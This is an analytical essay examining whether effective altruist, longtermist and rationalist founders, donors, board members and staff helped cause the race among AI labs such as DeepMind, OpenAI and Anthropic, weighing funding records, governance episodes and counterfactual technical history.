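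Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the terminology and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". She is married to Karnofsky, so her claim not to be an expert is hard to take at face value. Her rejection of the label is more reasonable, since a person can marry an effective altruist without becoming one. Her brother wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Such pledges are familiar among effective altruists, but many rich people who have never heard of the movement have promised to give away even more.

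There is strong evidence that Dario Amodei moved in effective altruist circles and acted on some of the movement's ideas. The claim that "effective altruists founded Anthropic" could mean that all seven founders accepted that label, but no public document shows that they did.

### Distrust as a source of competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic began in much the same way. Each group of founders believed that AGI would be enormously powerful, decided that the people closest to building it could not be trusted, and started another lab to build it. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, such a group would have high enmity and would add a team to the race. Both usually raise the danger.

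xAI fits this pattern, with complications. Musk registered the company in Nevada in March 2023. In the same month he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked every lab to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In April he accused OpenAI of teaching its AI to lie and promised a "maximum truth-seeking" alternative. His distrust was real, but it was partly about ChatGPT's politics. He had also failed to get control of OpenAI in 2017, so he might have wanted a lab of his own even if he had thought OpenAI was well run.

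Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, is a clearer case, although his parting statement to OpenAI did not suggest it. As a board member, he had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. When he resigned the following May, he said publicly that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. A month later he and two partners launched the new lab, with a safe superintelligence as its only planned product, and promised to protect the lab from short-term commercial pressure. In sworn testimony for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, he said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the vote. The testimony is more believable than the parting statement because he gave it under oath and it did not help his relations with OpenAI.

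Labs founded out of distrust sometimes still consider joining forces. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* reports that the trial confirmed OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed a merger during the few days in 2023 when Altman was out as OpenAI's CEO. That suggests the objection to Altman's leadership mattered a good deal, at least to some of the people involved.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, drew a harsher conclusion from the trial. He asked whether anybody really believed that love of humanity was driving any of this. "It's power," he told Axios. The exhibits do show a great deal of ambition, but the two motives are hard to separate. Even public-spirited people will want AGI for themselves if they expect it to give its owner control of the world and trust nobody else with it. Altman testified that he and the others had started OpenAI partly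 because "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". Sutskever and Brockman used that principle against Musk, who had helped found OpenAI to stop Hassabis from getting such control.

Looking only at people who founded labs can exaggerate how often distrust of one lab leads to another. People who distrust a lab may also start an evaluator, join an existing competitor or leave the industry altogether. Paul Christiano left OpenAI at around the same time as Amodei's group and set up a nonprofit to study alignment, from which METR later grew. Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and went to Anthropic. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic without starting a rival. Besides distrust, the founders of new frontier labs had access to people willing to pay for enormous amounts of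 computing power.

### Founders from outside the movements

Several important labs have founders with no known tie to longtermism, effective altruism or the rationalists. Jeff Dean, Andrew Ng and Greg Corrado started Google Brain in 2011 to see what very large neural networks could do with Google's computers. Yann LeCun, who is sceptical that AI will cause human extinction, was the first head of Facebook's lab. Aidan Gomez of Cohere had done research at Google. Brockman had worked in payments software before OpenAI, although he quickly began talking about AGI and its dangers.

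Liang Wenfeng built DeepSeek with his hedge fund's stock of chips, and told a Chinese interviewer in 2023 that curiosity about AGI was his main motive. That same year, Arthur Mensch left Google DeepMind and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix left Meta to found the French company Mistral. They promised open models as an alternative to a few closed American labs. They too did not want a handful of companies to control AI, but not because they thought it was likely to kill everyone.

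## Money, board seats and staff from the longtermist and rationalist movements

People close to longtermism, effective altruism or the rationalists paid for much of the early work at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and for very little of it since. These are the main payments:

| Date | Who paid | Lab | Sum and form | Stated purpose | Tie to the movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | Peter Thiel's firm, Founders Fund | DeepMind | About £1.4 million for shares | Not stated | Thiel was a main donor to the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) |
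| Before 2014 | Jaan Tallinn | DeepMind | Undisclosed sum for shares | To be around AI companies and talk to their people | Co-founder of the Future of Life Institute |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million grant over three years | A part in the lab's approach to safety and governance | Effective altruism's largest grantmaker |
| May 2021 | Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and others | Anthropic | $124 million for shares | Research towards reliable and steerable AI | Close for the three named, unclear for some of the others |
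| 2021, announced in 2022 | Sam Bankman-Fried's companies, FTX and Alameda Research | Anthropic | $500 million for shares | Infrastructure for large-scale safety research | Bankman-Fried was effective altruism's most famous donor |

The OpenAI grant is the best documented, because Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasoning at length and Good Ventures, the foundation behind it, lists the same grant. Anthropic (2021) named the main investors in its first round, which raised $124 million. They included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, so the movements did not supply all of the money. The announcement names Moskovitz himself. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* says he invested through Open Philanthropy, but Anthropic is more likely to know who bought its shares.

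Tallinn led that round. He invested about $60 million over two rounds, according to a Forbes estimate in CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*. Rzeczpospolita's *Estoński miliarder przewidział potęgę Anthropic. Teraz może zostać jednym z największych wygranych* mistakenly credits him with the whole round.

FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2021 and held about 7.8% of the company when a court let it sell the stake during its bankruptcy, according to a report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute. Some accounts date the investment to 2022, probably because Anthropic announced the funding round in April of that year.

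DeepMind's early funding is harder to check because the company worked in near-secrecy. The figure for Thiel comes from *Genius Makers*, a 2021 book by the journalist Cade Metz, who puts the whole first round at £2 million. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* describes Tallinn as an early backer and board member of DeepMind, but does not give the amount he invested.

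### Large shares of small totals

Each payment looks large or trivial depending on what one compares it with.

| Payment | Compared with the lab's early money | Compared with a later sum |
|---|---|---|
| Thiel's investment in DeepMind | 70% of the first round | 0.35% of the £400 million that Google reportedly paid for the company |
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI | About 22% of all donations to the nonprofit | 0.23% of Microsoft's $13 billion |
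| Anthropic's 2021 round | Everything the company had announced by then | 0.09% of the $141.1 billion it had raised by June 2026 |
| FTX's investment in Anthropic | 71% of the first two rounds combined | 0.35% of the same $141.1 billion |

The Anthropic total comes from Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. The early OpenAI total comes from the company, which said in March 2024 that its nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, or about $135 million. That total covers several years, so it doesn't show what share the grant made up in March 2017. But the New York Times reported that OpenAI spent about $11 million in 2016, so a promise of $10 million a year nearly equaled the previous year's spending.

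Counting Musk as part of the movements raises their share of OpenAI's donations from 22% to about 56%. He never formally joined any of them, so the more cautious figure of 22% seems better to me.

Early money can matter more than its size suggests because a lab that cannot pay salaries this year won't survive to attract a large investor such as Microsoft three years later. Early investors also get far more of the company for each dollar. Tallinn's roughly $60 million became a stake worth $15.6 billion at Anthropic's listing price, or 260 times as much. A first investor whom researchers respect may also help a founder recruit them, although that effect is hard to quantify.

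The labs may not have needed these particular donors. Tallinn told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", which was possible only if other investors were ready to fund the lab. In that case the lab would have existed without him, and his money changed only who owned the shares. That would defend him against the charge of starting a race, but the most he could then claim for his investment is some influence over the lab. If no other investors were ready, he displaced nobody and helped create a competitor.

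There is limited evidence both ways on whether Anthropic could have raised its early money elsewhere. NDTV Profit, citing CNBC, reports that people familiar with Tallinn's investment said he did not expect to profit from it, which suggests that an ordinary investor might have refused. Rzeczpospolita, also citing CNBC, reports that effective altruism helped bring in a significant part of Anthropic's early capital. But commercial money followed quickly. Google had invested $300 million by spring 2023, and that autumn Amazon promised up to $4 billion and Google up to $2 billion more. Anthropic relied mainly on funding from people in these movements for less than two years.

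### How little control the investors got

Tallinn has said that he invests in AI companies so that he can be around and talk to people. He led Anthropic's first funding round, but less than two years later the company did not sign the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. Its co-founder Jack Clark told Semafor that Anthropic never signs petitions.

He told Semafor that "Plan A failed," although he still thought Anthropic was the most careful of the leading labs. CzechCrunch reports that he later told the Wall Street Journal that a safety-focused company was great to have but also a form of proliferation. He offered to support OpenAI's safety research but put no money into the company.

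Dario Amodei has said that he saw enough warning signs about Bankman-Fried to keep him off Anthropic's board and sell him shares without votes. His stake was the largest early investment in Anthropic from an effective altruist. After FTX collapsed, the people running its bankruptcy sold the stake to raise money for its customers and other creditors, and by mid-2024 it belonged to ordinary investors and a Gulf state. Court documents in Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* show that the largest buyer in the first sale was a company linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, which took nearly $500 million of the shares. Other buyers included the trading firm Jane Street and funds managed by Fidelity. A second sale brought in $452 million, for a total of about $1.3 billion, according to crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*.

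### What Open Philanthropy got for $30 million

OpenAI had asked only for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support in return for a seat on OpenAI's board for its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. He and one other director would oversee the lab's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

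Open Philanthropy expected the money it gave OpenAI to do some good, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two leading labs explicitly trying to build transformative AI. It thought that if such AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that only studied the risks. A seat on OpenAI's board might therefore be worth more than another grant to outside researchers.

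When OpenAI launched, it stressed spreading AI as widely as possible, but Open Philanthropy worried that some breakthroughs might need to stay secret. By 2017, Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement between the two organisations.

Open Philanthropy disclosed on the grant page that a second OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, was, like Dario Amodei, one of its advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. The donor was therefore relying partly on advice from people who worked for the recipient. Open Philanthropy says it also consulted other labs and safety organisations, and the disclosure is to its credit, but readers could reasonably wonder how hard the two sides had bargained.

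Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, suggested that if Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant meant little to OpenAI financially, the lab's main gain was a respected donor's endorsement of it as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The assumption that OpenAI hardly needed the money was reasonable in 2017, because its backers had announced $1 billion in commitments. They delivered only a fraction of that, so the money mattered more than Hoffman supposed. He could still be right about the endorsement, which may have made it easier for researchers worried about safety to take a job there.

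It is hard to say what Karnofsky achieved on the board. OpenAI created its for-profit arm and accepted Microsoft's first investment while he was a director, though he may not have wanted to prevent either. Open Philanthropy had said it would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities, with a fuller review after three years. It does not appear to have published that review.

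Karnofsky defended the grant to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023. He accepted that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, and that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world for this reason. But he called that highly debatable, and said that much of the grant's purpose was to take part in the lab's early decisions. He also thought OpenAI cared more about the risks than whatever company would otherwise have taken its place. Karnofsky is not a neutral judge, because he made the grant and sat on OpenAI's board.

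### The directors who removed Sam Altman

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner joined the board that September. She had worked at Open Philanthropy before moving to a Georgetown University research centre that Open Philanthropy had launched with a $55 million grant. Another director, Tasha McCauley, was also on the board of the British charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism.

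On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. The four were Toner, McCauley, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora. D'Angelo was also a director of Moskovitz's software company, which ties him to a donor but not to either movement. Toner and McCauley supplied half the votes and could not have dismissed Altman without the other two.

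They also depended on chance. Three directors had left earlier that year, and OpenAI had not replaced them. Four votes would not have been a majority on the old board of nine.

The board said it dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications", though many people took the dismissal for an attempt by effective altruists to slow AI down. Toner later said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust and found that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. OpenAI commissioned the review and never published it in full. But Sutskever's testimony also suggests that effective altruism was not the cause, because he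 had no known link to the movement and said he had been considering the dismissal for at least a year.

The decision lasted five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought Altman back. Many were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, so they had money at stake as well as loyalty. Altman returned, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. The directors had the legal power to dismiss the head of a leading lab, but they could not make the staff and investors accept it.

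### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave a similar power to people outside the company through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can replace most of the board. When Anthropic introduced the first five trustees in September 2023, all of them had some tie to effective altruism or longtermism, on a generous count:

- Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy
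- Zach Robinson, who ran the American arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism's parent organisation
- Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell
- Kanika Bahl, the head of Evidence Action, a global health charity that GiveWell has long supported
- Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, who had once worked at the Future of Humanity Institute

Some of these ties are loose, and Matheny and Christiano left within a year. Financial Express reports that the prospectus describes a broader group of five independent trustees, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who had moved to Open Philanthropy, was on the company's board until 2024. The prospectus's table of shareholdings lists four outside directors: a co-founder of Netflix, a former finance chief of Microsoft, the head of the drug company Novartis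 and a venture capitalist.

The trust also has less power than its right to choose directors suggests. thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, says the founders and employees together can overrule it. Employees vote on such special matters through a separate class of shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to how much stock they have pledged to charity. This favours effective altruists if they pledge more than their colleagues. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, but not one designed for AI safety. The trust would also have no effective response if most of the staff threatened to resign, as they did at OpenAI.

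### Career advice and the number of staff

The charity 80,000 Hours has advised effective altruists on jobs since 2011. For years it recommended work at leading AI labs, particularly on safety, and advertised their vacancies. In 2024 critics on LessWrong asked it to stop listing any OpenAI jobs, but it kept the ones in safety and security.

This advice could have strengthened the labs in two ways. A safety researcher may invent something that also improves a product, as happened at OpenAI when it trained models on people's ratings. A person who joins to work on safety may also move later to other work at the lab. Measuring the effect would require data on how many people took jobs because of the advice and what they did once hired, and no such data seems to be public.

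The nearest thing to a count of effective altruists at Anthropic is the number of employees who have taken Giving What We Can's 10% pledge. More than 60 current and former employees have done so, according to Financial Times figures in Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. Even if all of them still worked there, they would make up about 1% of its 5,300 employees. That is still far above the rate elsewhere, since around 10,000 people worldwide had taken the pledge by 2025 and most companies of that size probably have no pledgers. The figure leaves out effective altruists who never signed. It also doesn't show how many signers were among the first few dozen employees, who had the most influence on what the company became.

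Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* gives a much larger number, reporting that about half of the employees take part in the company's programme for matching donations of shares. But the programme could also appeal to employees who aren't effective altruists, since the company adds up to three shares for every one given away.

### Who gains from Anthropic's shares now

Most of Anthropic belongs to people and companies with no connection to these movements. Google and Amazon together own more than a quarter of it. Nolan (2026) valued Google's stake at roughly $135 billion in June, when the whole company was worth $965 billion, and noted that Microsoft and Nvidia had committed a combined $15 billion in late 2025. Forbes estimates Tallinn's holding at 1.15%. He has never published the figure, and told Äripäev only that later funding rounds had diluted it heavily (*Jaan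 Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini*, 2025).

The movements' strongest remaining link to the shares is through what their owners have promised to give away. The seven founders' pledge to donate 80% of their equity was worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, though Dagens PS points out that they can withdraw it. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays three further estimates from TechCrunch:

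| Source of the donations | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| The company's own Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of the shares | About $80 billion |
| Employees' pledges | About $23 billion |
| The company's contribution to match those pledges | About $53 billion |

The founders' pledge may partly overlap with the employees' figures, so adding them could count some money twice. The values also change with the share price, and the temporary limits on selling shares also apply to donating them.

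TechCrunch's interviews suggest that employees will send much of this money to groups connected with effective altruism and AI safety. Woo reports in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that charities are already courting these employees. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July because it expected far more funding for such work.

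This creates a conflict of interest for the people best placed to judge Anthropic. A group that studies AI risk may hope for a grant from the company's employees, and the grant will be bigger if the shares go up. If a law that slowed every lab cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, the Public Benefit Fund alone would lose about $8 billion, roughly as much as Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes since 2014. A researcher who supported that law would be arguing against the interests of her likely donors, and perhaps those of charities she admires.

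The founders would still have an interest in the company's growth after giving the money away. Each owned shares worth about $20 billion at the listing price, so one who kept the pledge would still have about $4 billion. A founder who wants to end malaria has a moral reason, as well as a financial one, to want the company to be worth more. Donors can also keep influence over the company after giving away shares. According to Financial Express, Dario Amodei can vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are accounts from which donors recommend gifts to charities.

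A conflict of interest doesn't prove bias. The Future of Life Institute's index gave Anthropic its highest grade while Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, owned billions of dollars' worth of the company. But outside experts did the grading, and the institute has campaigned for pauses that would probably have hurt Anthropic's investors. Tallinn also kept calling for limits on AI as his stake grew.

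Donors could reduce the conflict by selling their shares when the restrictions end and putting the money into something unrelated to AI. Until then, disclosure would help. A spokesperson for Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, told the New York Times that the couple moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. They have not said which nonprofit now owns the shares, although in 2017 Open Philanthropy disclosed details as personal as who shared a house with its director.

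## Would there have been a race without these movements?

Longtermists, effective altruists and rationalists helped fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in their first years. This does not show that the labs needed their money, much less that there would have been no race without it.

Critics often fail to separate three claims. The first is that the movements spread the idea that AGI was near and would decide the future. The second is that particular labs could not have started without the movements' money, contacts or recruits. The third is that the movements made the race begin sooner or become more intense.

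A historian can show that an idea came from the movements only with something a founder wrote before starting a lab, such as Sam Altman's blog posts of early 2015, and evidence of who else was spreading the idea. Showing that a lab depended on the movements requires knowing which other investors and researchers were available at the time. It is hardest to show that the movements changed when the race happened, because that depends on what every rival would have done. If Google had been about to build the same models as OpenAI, those models might have arrived at the same time even if OpenAI owed its existence to the movements.

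### One ideology or several

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, give the broadest account, a 2024 paper that traces the pursuit of AGI to seven ideologies they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance people with technology. Extropians and cosmists hope to settle space and create new kinds of mind, and singularitarians expect superhuman machines fairly soon.

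According to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), Gebru and Torres read what leading figures had written, used press investigations to trace the funding, and drew on histories of eugenics. They concluded that the seven TESCREAL ideologies share roots in twentieth-century eugenics, many of the same members, a belief that AGI will bring either paradise or doom, and a preoccupation with IQ. Billionaires drawn to these ideas then paid for research on AGI. Gebru and Torres also object to the goal of building AGI, because nobody can design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything.

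Gebru and Torres make a stronger claim about causes in some places than in others. In the paper, they say the ideologies drive the race even though many people working on AGI do not hold them. The abstract, on *The TESCREAL Bundle* page of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, limits the claim to "much of" the goal of building AGI. In a later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, Torres says the paper argues that the race emerged out of the movement. Torres went further in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, calling it plausible that without the doomers "there probably wouldn't be an AGI race right now at all".

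The methods Jaiswal describes cannot support that last claim, because testing it requires studying the companies and researchers who had nothing to do with these ideas.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on the TESCREAL thesis, describes a more specific mechanism in which the threat of apocalypse made believers want to develop AGI first instead of stopping. That fits Altman's 2015 email to Elon Musk, which argued that somebody other than Google should develop AGI first. But this explanation doesn't depend on the history of eugenics, because a person can fear a rival's AGI without having inherited anything from the eugenicists.

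Brennan objects in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that Torres treats people who disagree with each other as followers of one doctrine. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to enhance humans or settle space. The TESCREAL label also covers both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an indefinite halt to AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delay costs lives. Brennan accepts that the two men share assumptions that outsiders may miss, for instance that AI is among the technologies that will shape the future most. These assumptions help explain why both men care so much about AI, but they cannot explain why anyone races, since they can lead people to demand either a ban or more speed.

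Motives are also hard to tell from justifications. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that companies and investors use longtermist ethics to present AGI as a duty, and gives Andreessen as an example. Yet the deaths he wants AI to prevent, from causes such as car crashes and pandemics, matter to anyone who cares about people alive today. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats the promise of AGI as central to the companies' pitch to investors. If so, companies seeking billions of dollars would have had a reason to promise something enormous even if no philosopher had written about superintelligence.

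### Warnings that attracted builders

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay for Palladium magazine, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that people who feared superintelligence inspired some software entrepreneurs to try to build it by telling them it was achievable and immensely powerful. He adds that leaders of the movements let the labs recruit at their conferences from 2015 and only began to criticise the labs publicly in 2022.

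He also argues that they should have seen it coming. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, including the head of MIRI at the time, whether a campaign to raise awareness might speed up the research it warned against. He writes that both already knew the argument and thought it entirely plausible, but neither gave a reason to think the benefits would outweigh the harm. This is his recollection twelve years later. If it is accurate, it shows that they had foreseen the danger, but it doesn't show that raising awareness sped up the research.

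His account of OpenAI is too sweeping. He says that Yudkowsky's arguments explicitly inspired the founding team, which is plausible for Altman but much less so for Greg Brockman, who came from payments software. He also gives no figures for his claim that the movements supplied a substantial share of the labs' best researchers.

An admission from inside the rationalist community is harder to dismiss. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) gives Oliver Habryka's and Ben Pace's reasons for closing the Berkeley office that their organisation, Lightcone, ran for people concerned with existential risk. Habryka wrote that alignment ideas and the two communities had "played a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He said he would feel better about a world without the three labs, though he was "quite uncertain". He added that his side seemed to have had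 a large counterfactual effect on when AGI would arrive. Pace's message was more about how the office worked and his loss of faith in projects such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

In an earlier message, Habryka reasoned that people worried about AGI had probably sped it up, because they had made a very large share of the progress towards it. He saw another possible explanation, that the movements attracted clever people who were open to strange ideas and might have gone into AI anyway. Habryka had spent almost a decade building this community and had nothing obvious to gain from the admission. Still, guilt can lead people to exaggerate their own side's importance, and he offered an impression rather than a measurement.

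Altman has given Yudkowsky similar credit. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind get funding, and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He joked that Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. Salon, which quotes the post with light edits, says Altman was partly trolling a man who had complained about the race. The joke makes the post weak evidence by itself. Altman's blog posts from before OpenAI existed support what he said about the influence of Yudkowsky's ideas, but not his further claim that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI.

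People with opposite views of AI agree that the warnings backfired. Torres wants to stop the race and Habryka regrets his part in it, whereas Landau-Taylor sees no reason to expect AGI soon and admires the technology. *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls the "Doomsters" the greatest accelerationists and congratulates them on their influence. This agreement is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be, because the post comments on Habryka's message, and Torres and Landau-Taylor rely on some of the same events, such as Peter Thiel's and Jaan Tallinn's investments in DeepMind.

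The movements warned that AGI would be extremely powerful and could kill everyone. In the formal models, believing in AGI's power raises the value of winning, while believing in the danger can make a lab more careful. A founder who believes both but trusts himself more than he trusts his rivals may decide to hurry. Habryka thought this was the usual result, since learning about the risk did not seem to have made people more hesitant to race.

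### Whether the movements made up for it

The same donors also paid for most of the early research on keeping advanced AI under control. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute used a donation from Musk to fund 37 research projects, and Open Philanthropy later became the field's main funder. People from these circles founded organisations that test and monitor models, including METR and Redwood Research.

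Whether this made up for faster progress depends on how much safety work the movements added and how much sooner they made AGI arrive. Suppose AGI takes ten years with the movements and fifteen without them, and that 500 people work on safety throughout in the first case and 200 in the second. The movements then lead to 5,000 person-years of safety research instead of 3,000, so the world may be better prepared despite having less time. If 400 people worked on safety without the movements, the slower world would get more research, at 6,000 person-years.

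A total like this treats all research as equally useful. Researchers may learn more from capable models than from weak ones, as Dario Amodei argued when he compared early AI to bacteria. Some problems may also require insights that build on one another, so a hundred people working for one year could not match ten people working for ten years. Marginal Revolution adds that without progress in AI there would be no real interest in safety. If that is right, the slower world would have had fewer safety researchers for most of its fifteen years.

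Training models on people's ratings, which began as safety research, may also have sped up AI development. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, among them Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Shane Legg, published the method in 2017, and OpenAI later applied it to language models. In OpenAI's 2022 tests, people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Habryka guessed that this research had removed an obstacle to selling language models and brought in a lot of investment. Christiano argued in 2023 that simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well. If he is right, the labs would soon have had a usable chatbot anyway.

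The movements were never united behind the labs. Hoffman criticised Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI in 2017, and Yudkowsky has called for large AI data centres to shut down. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether the excuse that somebody else would build dangerous AI instead would still hold if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because it thought its product might kill everyone. These objections are a good reply to anyone who blames every effective altruist for the race. But they are weak evidence about whether the movements helped cause it, because a movement can help start something that many of its members oppose.

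### What happened without them

Much of the technology behind the race came from people with no known tie to longtermism, effective altruism or the rationalists.

| Date | Event | Known tie to the movements |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Nvidia releases CUDA, software that lets graphics chips do general calculations | None |
| 2011 | Google starts Google Brain | None |
| 2012 | Three Toronto researchers win an image-recognition contest with a neural network | None at the time; one of them, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI |
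| 2013 | Baidu and Facebook set up deep learning labs | None |
| 2016 | DeepMind's AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol | Early investors and one founder |
| 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer | None |
| 2020 | OpenAI releases GPT-3 | Dario Amodei, who led the work, and an Open Philanthropy grant |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | The lab's founding and the early work on human feedback |

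The 2012 result started the commercial rush into deep learning, which trains networks with many layers. Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained their network on two Nvidia chips made for video games. With five guesses per picture, the network missed the right answer 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

That December the three researchers auctioned their new company, which had no products. In *Genius Makers*, Cade Metz describes bids from Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind. Google won with $44 million. Only DeepMind had a known connection to the movements, and it dropped out early. American and Chinese companies were therefore competing for the same people more than a year before Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and three years before OpenAI. But they wanted better speech recognition, search and advertising, and there is little sign that Microsoft or Baidu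 thought they were racing to AGI.

The transformer also came from ordinary commercial research. Eight researchers at Google designed it for translation and published it in 2017. It handles all the words in a passage at once instead of one after another, which makes it much easier to spread the training over many chips. Every leading language model since has relied on it or a close variant. Also in 2017, researchers at Baidu reported that a network's errors fall predictably as it gets more data. OpenAI published a more influential study of such patterns, known as scaling laws, in 2020.

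Meta's research was independent too. Under the sceptic Yann LeCun, Facebook's lab developed PyTorch, free software that much of the industry, including OpenAI, came to use for training models.

It is harder to tell whether Chinese research depended on these movements. Baidu invested in deep learning without needing encouragement from Californian rationalists. But the Chinese government published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 in July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat China's best player. The investor Kai-Fu Lee compared AlphaGo's effect in China to Sputnik's in the United States. If he is right, DeepMind, which had early rationalist backing, helped bring China into the race, though by then Google owned the lab and paid for its computers.

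The idea of AGI had other sources. Legg has said that a 1999 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil helped persuade him that human-level AI might come within decades. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists Google, Cisco and Nokia among the corporate founders of Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped start and which promotes fast-growing technologies. Gebru and Torres would count Kurzweil as a singularitarian, so his influence supports their thesis, but not the narrower claim that longtermists, effective altruists and rationalists were responsible.

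### What may have depended on them

OpenAI's decision to make language models much larger is more likely to reflect the movements' influence than any earlier breakthrough is. The basic approach was already common. Between January and October 2018, four groups published systems that first learned from large amounts of ordinary text and were then adapted to particular tasks. OpenAI's first GPT was the third, and Google's BERT was the fourth. BERT's designers made one version the same size as GPT to compare the two, so Google was already watching OpenAI.

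OpenAI then went further than anyone else. A language model's size is the number of parameters, or adjustable values, it contains. BERT had 340 million in October 2018, and a Microsoft model had 17 billion in February 2020, 50 times as many after 16 months. At that pace, another company would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion in late 2020, about half a year after GPT-3 came out. In fact, Huawei announced a model of similar size in April 2021, 11 months after GPT-3, when it already had OpenAI's success to copy. Without that example, companies would probably have taken longer to risk the money. OpenAI therefore seems to have sped up scaling by roughly a year or two, rather than a decade.

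ChatGPT mattered in a different way, because its technology was not far ahead of what other companies had. Google described its chatbot Meena in January 2020 but did not release it to the public. Two of its researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. Meta put a demo of Galactica, a scientific language model, online that November and withdrew it after three days because it produced convincing nonsense. ChatGPT came out less than two weeks later.

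If OpenAI had waited, the public would probably have discovered chatbots from somebody else before long. It is less certain that a different chatbot would have made Google declare an emergency. The movements also helped delay the release of one chatbot. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude in 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public.

### A world without OpenAI

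If Musk and Altman had not helped found OpenAI in 2015, the race would probably have begun later.

Google would have owned both DeepMind and Google Brain and had no equally ambitious rival. It had little reason to hurry a chatbot to market, since it earned about $150 billion from search advertising in 2021 and a chatbot that answered questions directly could put some of that at risk. Without OpenAI, there would have been no OpenAI staff to leave and found Anthropic, and Musk would not have been competing with a company he had lost. Investors would not have seen from GPT-3 how much more capable a model could become through size alone. The world might have had one secretive leader, several companies selling translation and image recognition, and few executives talking about AGI.

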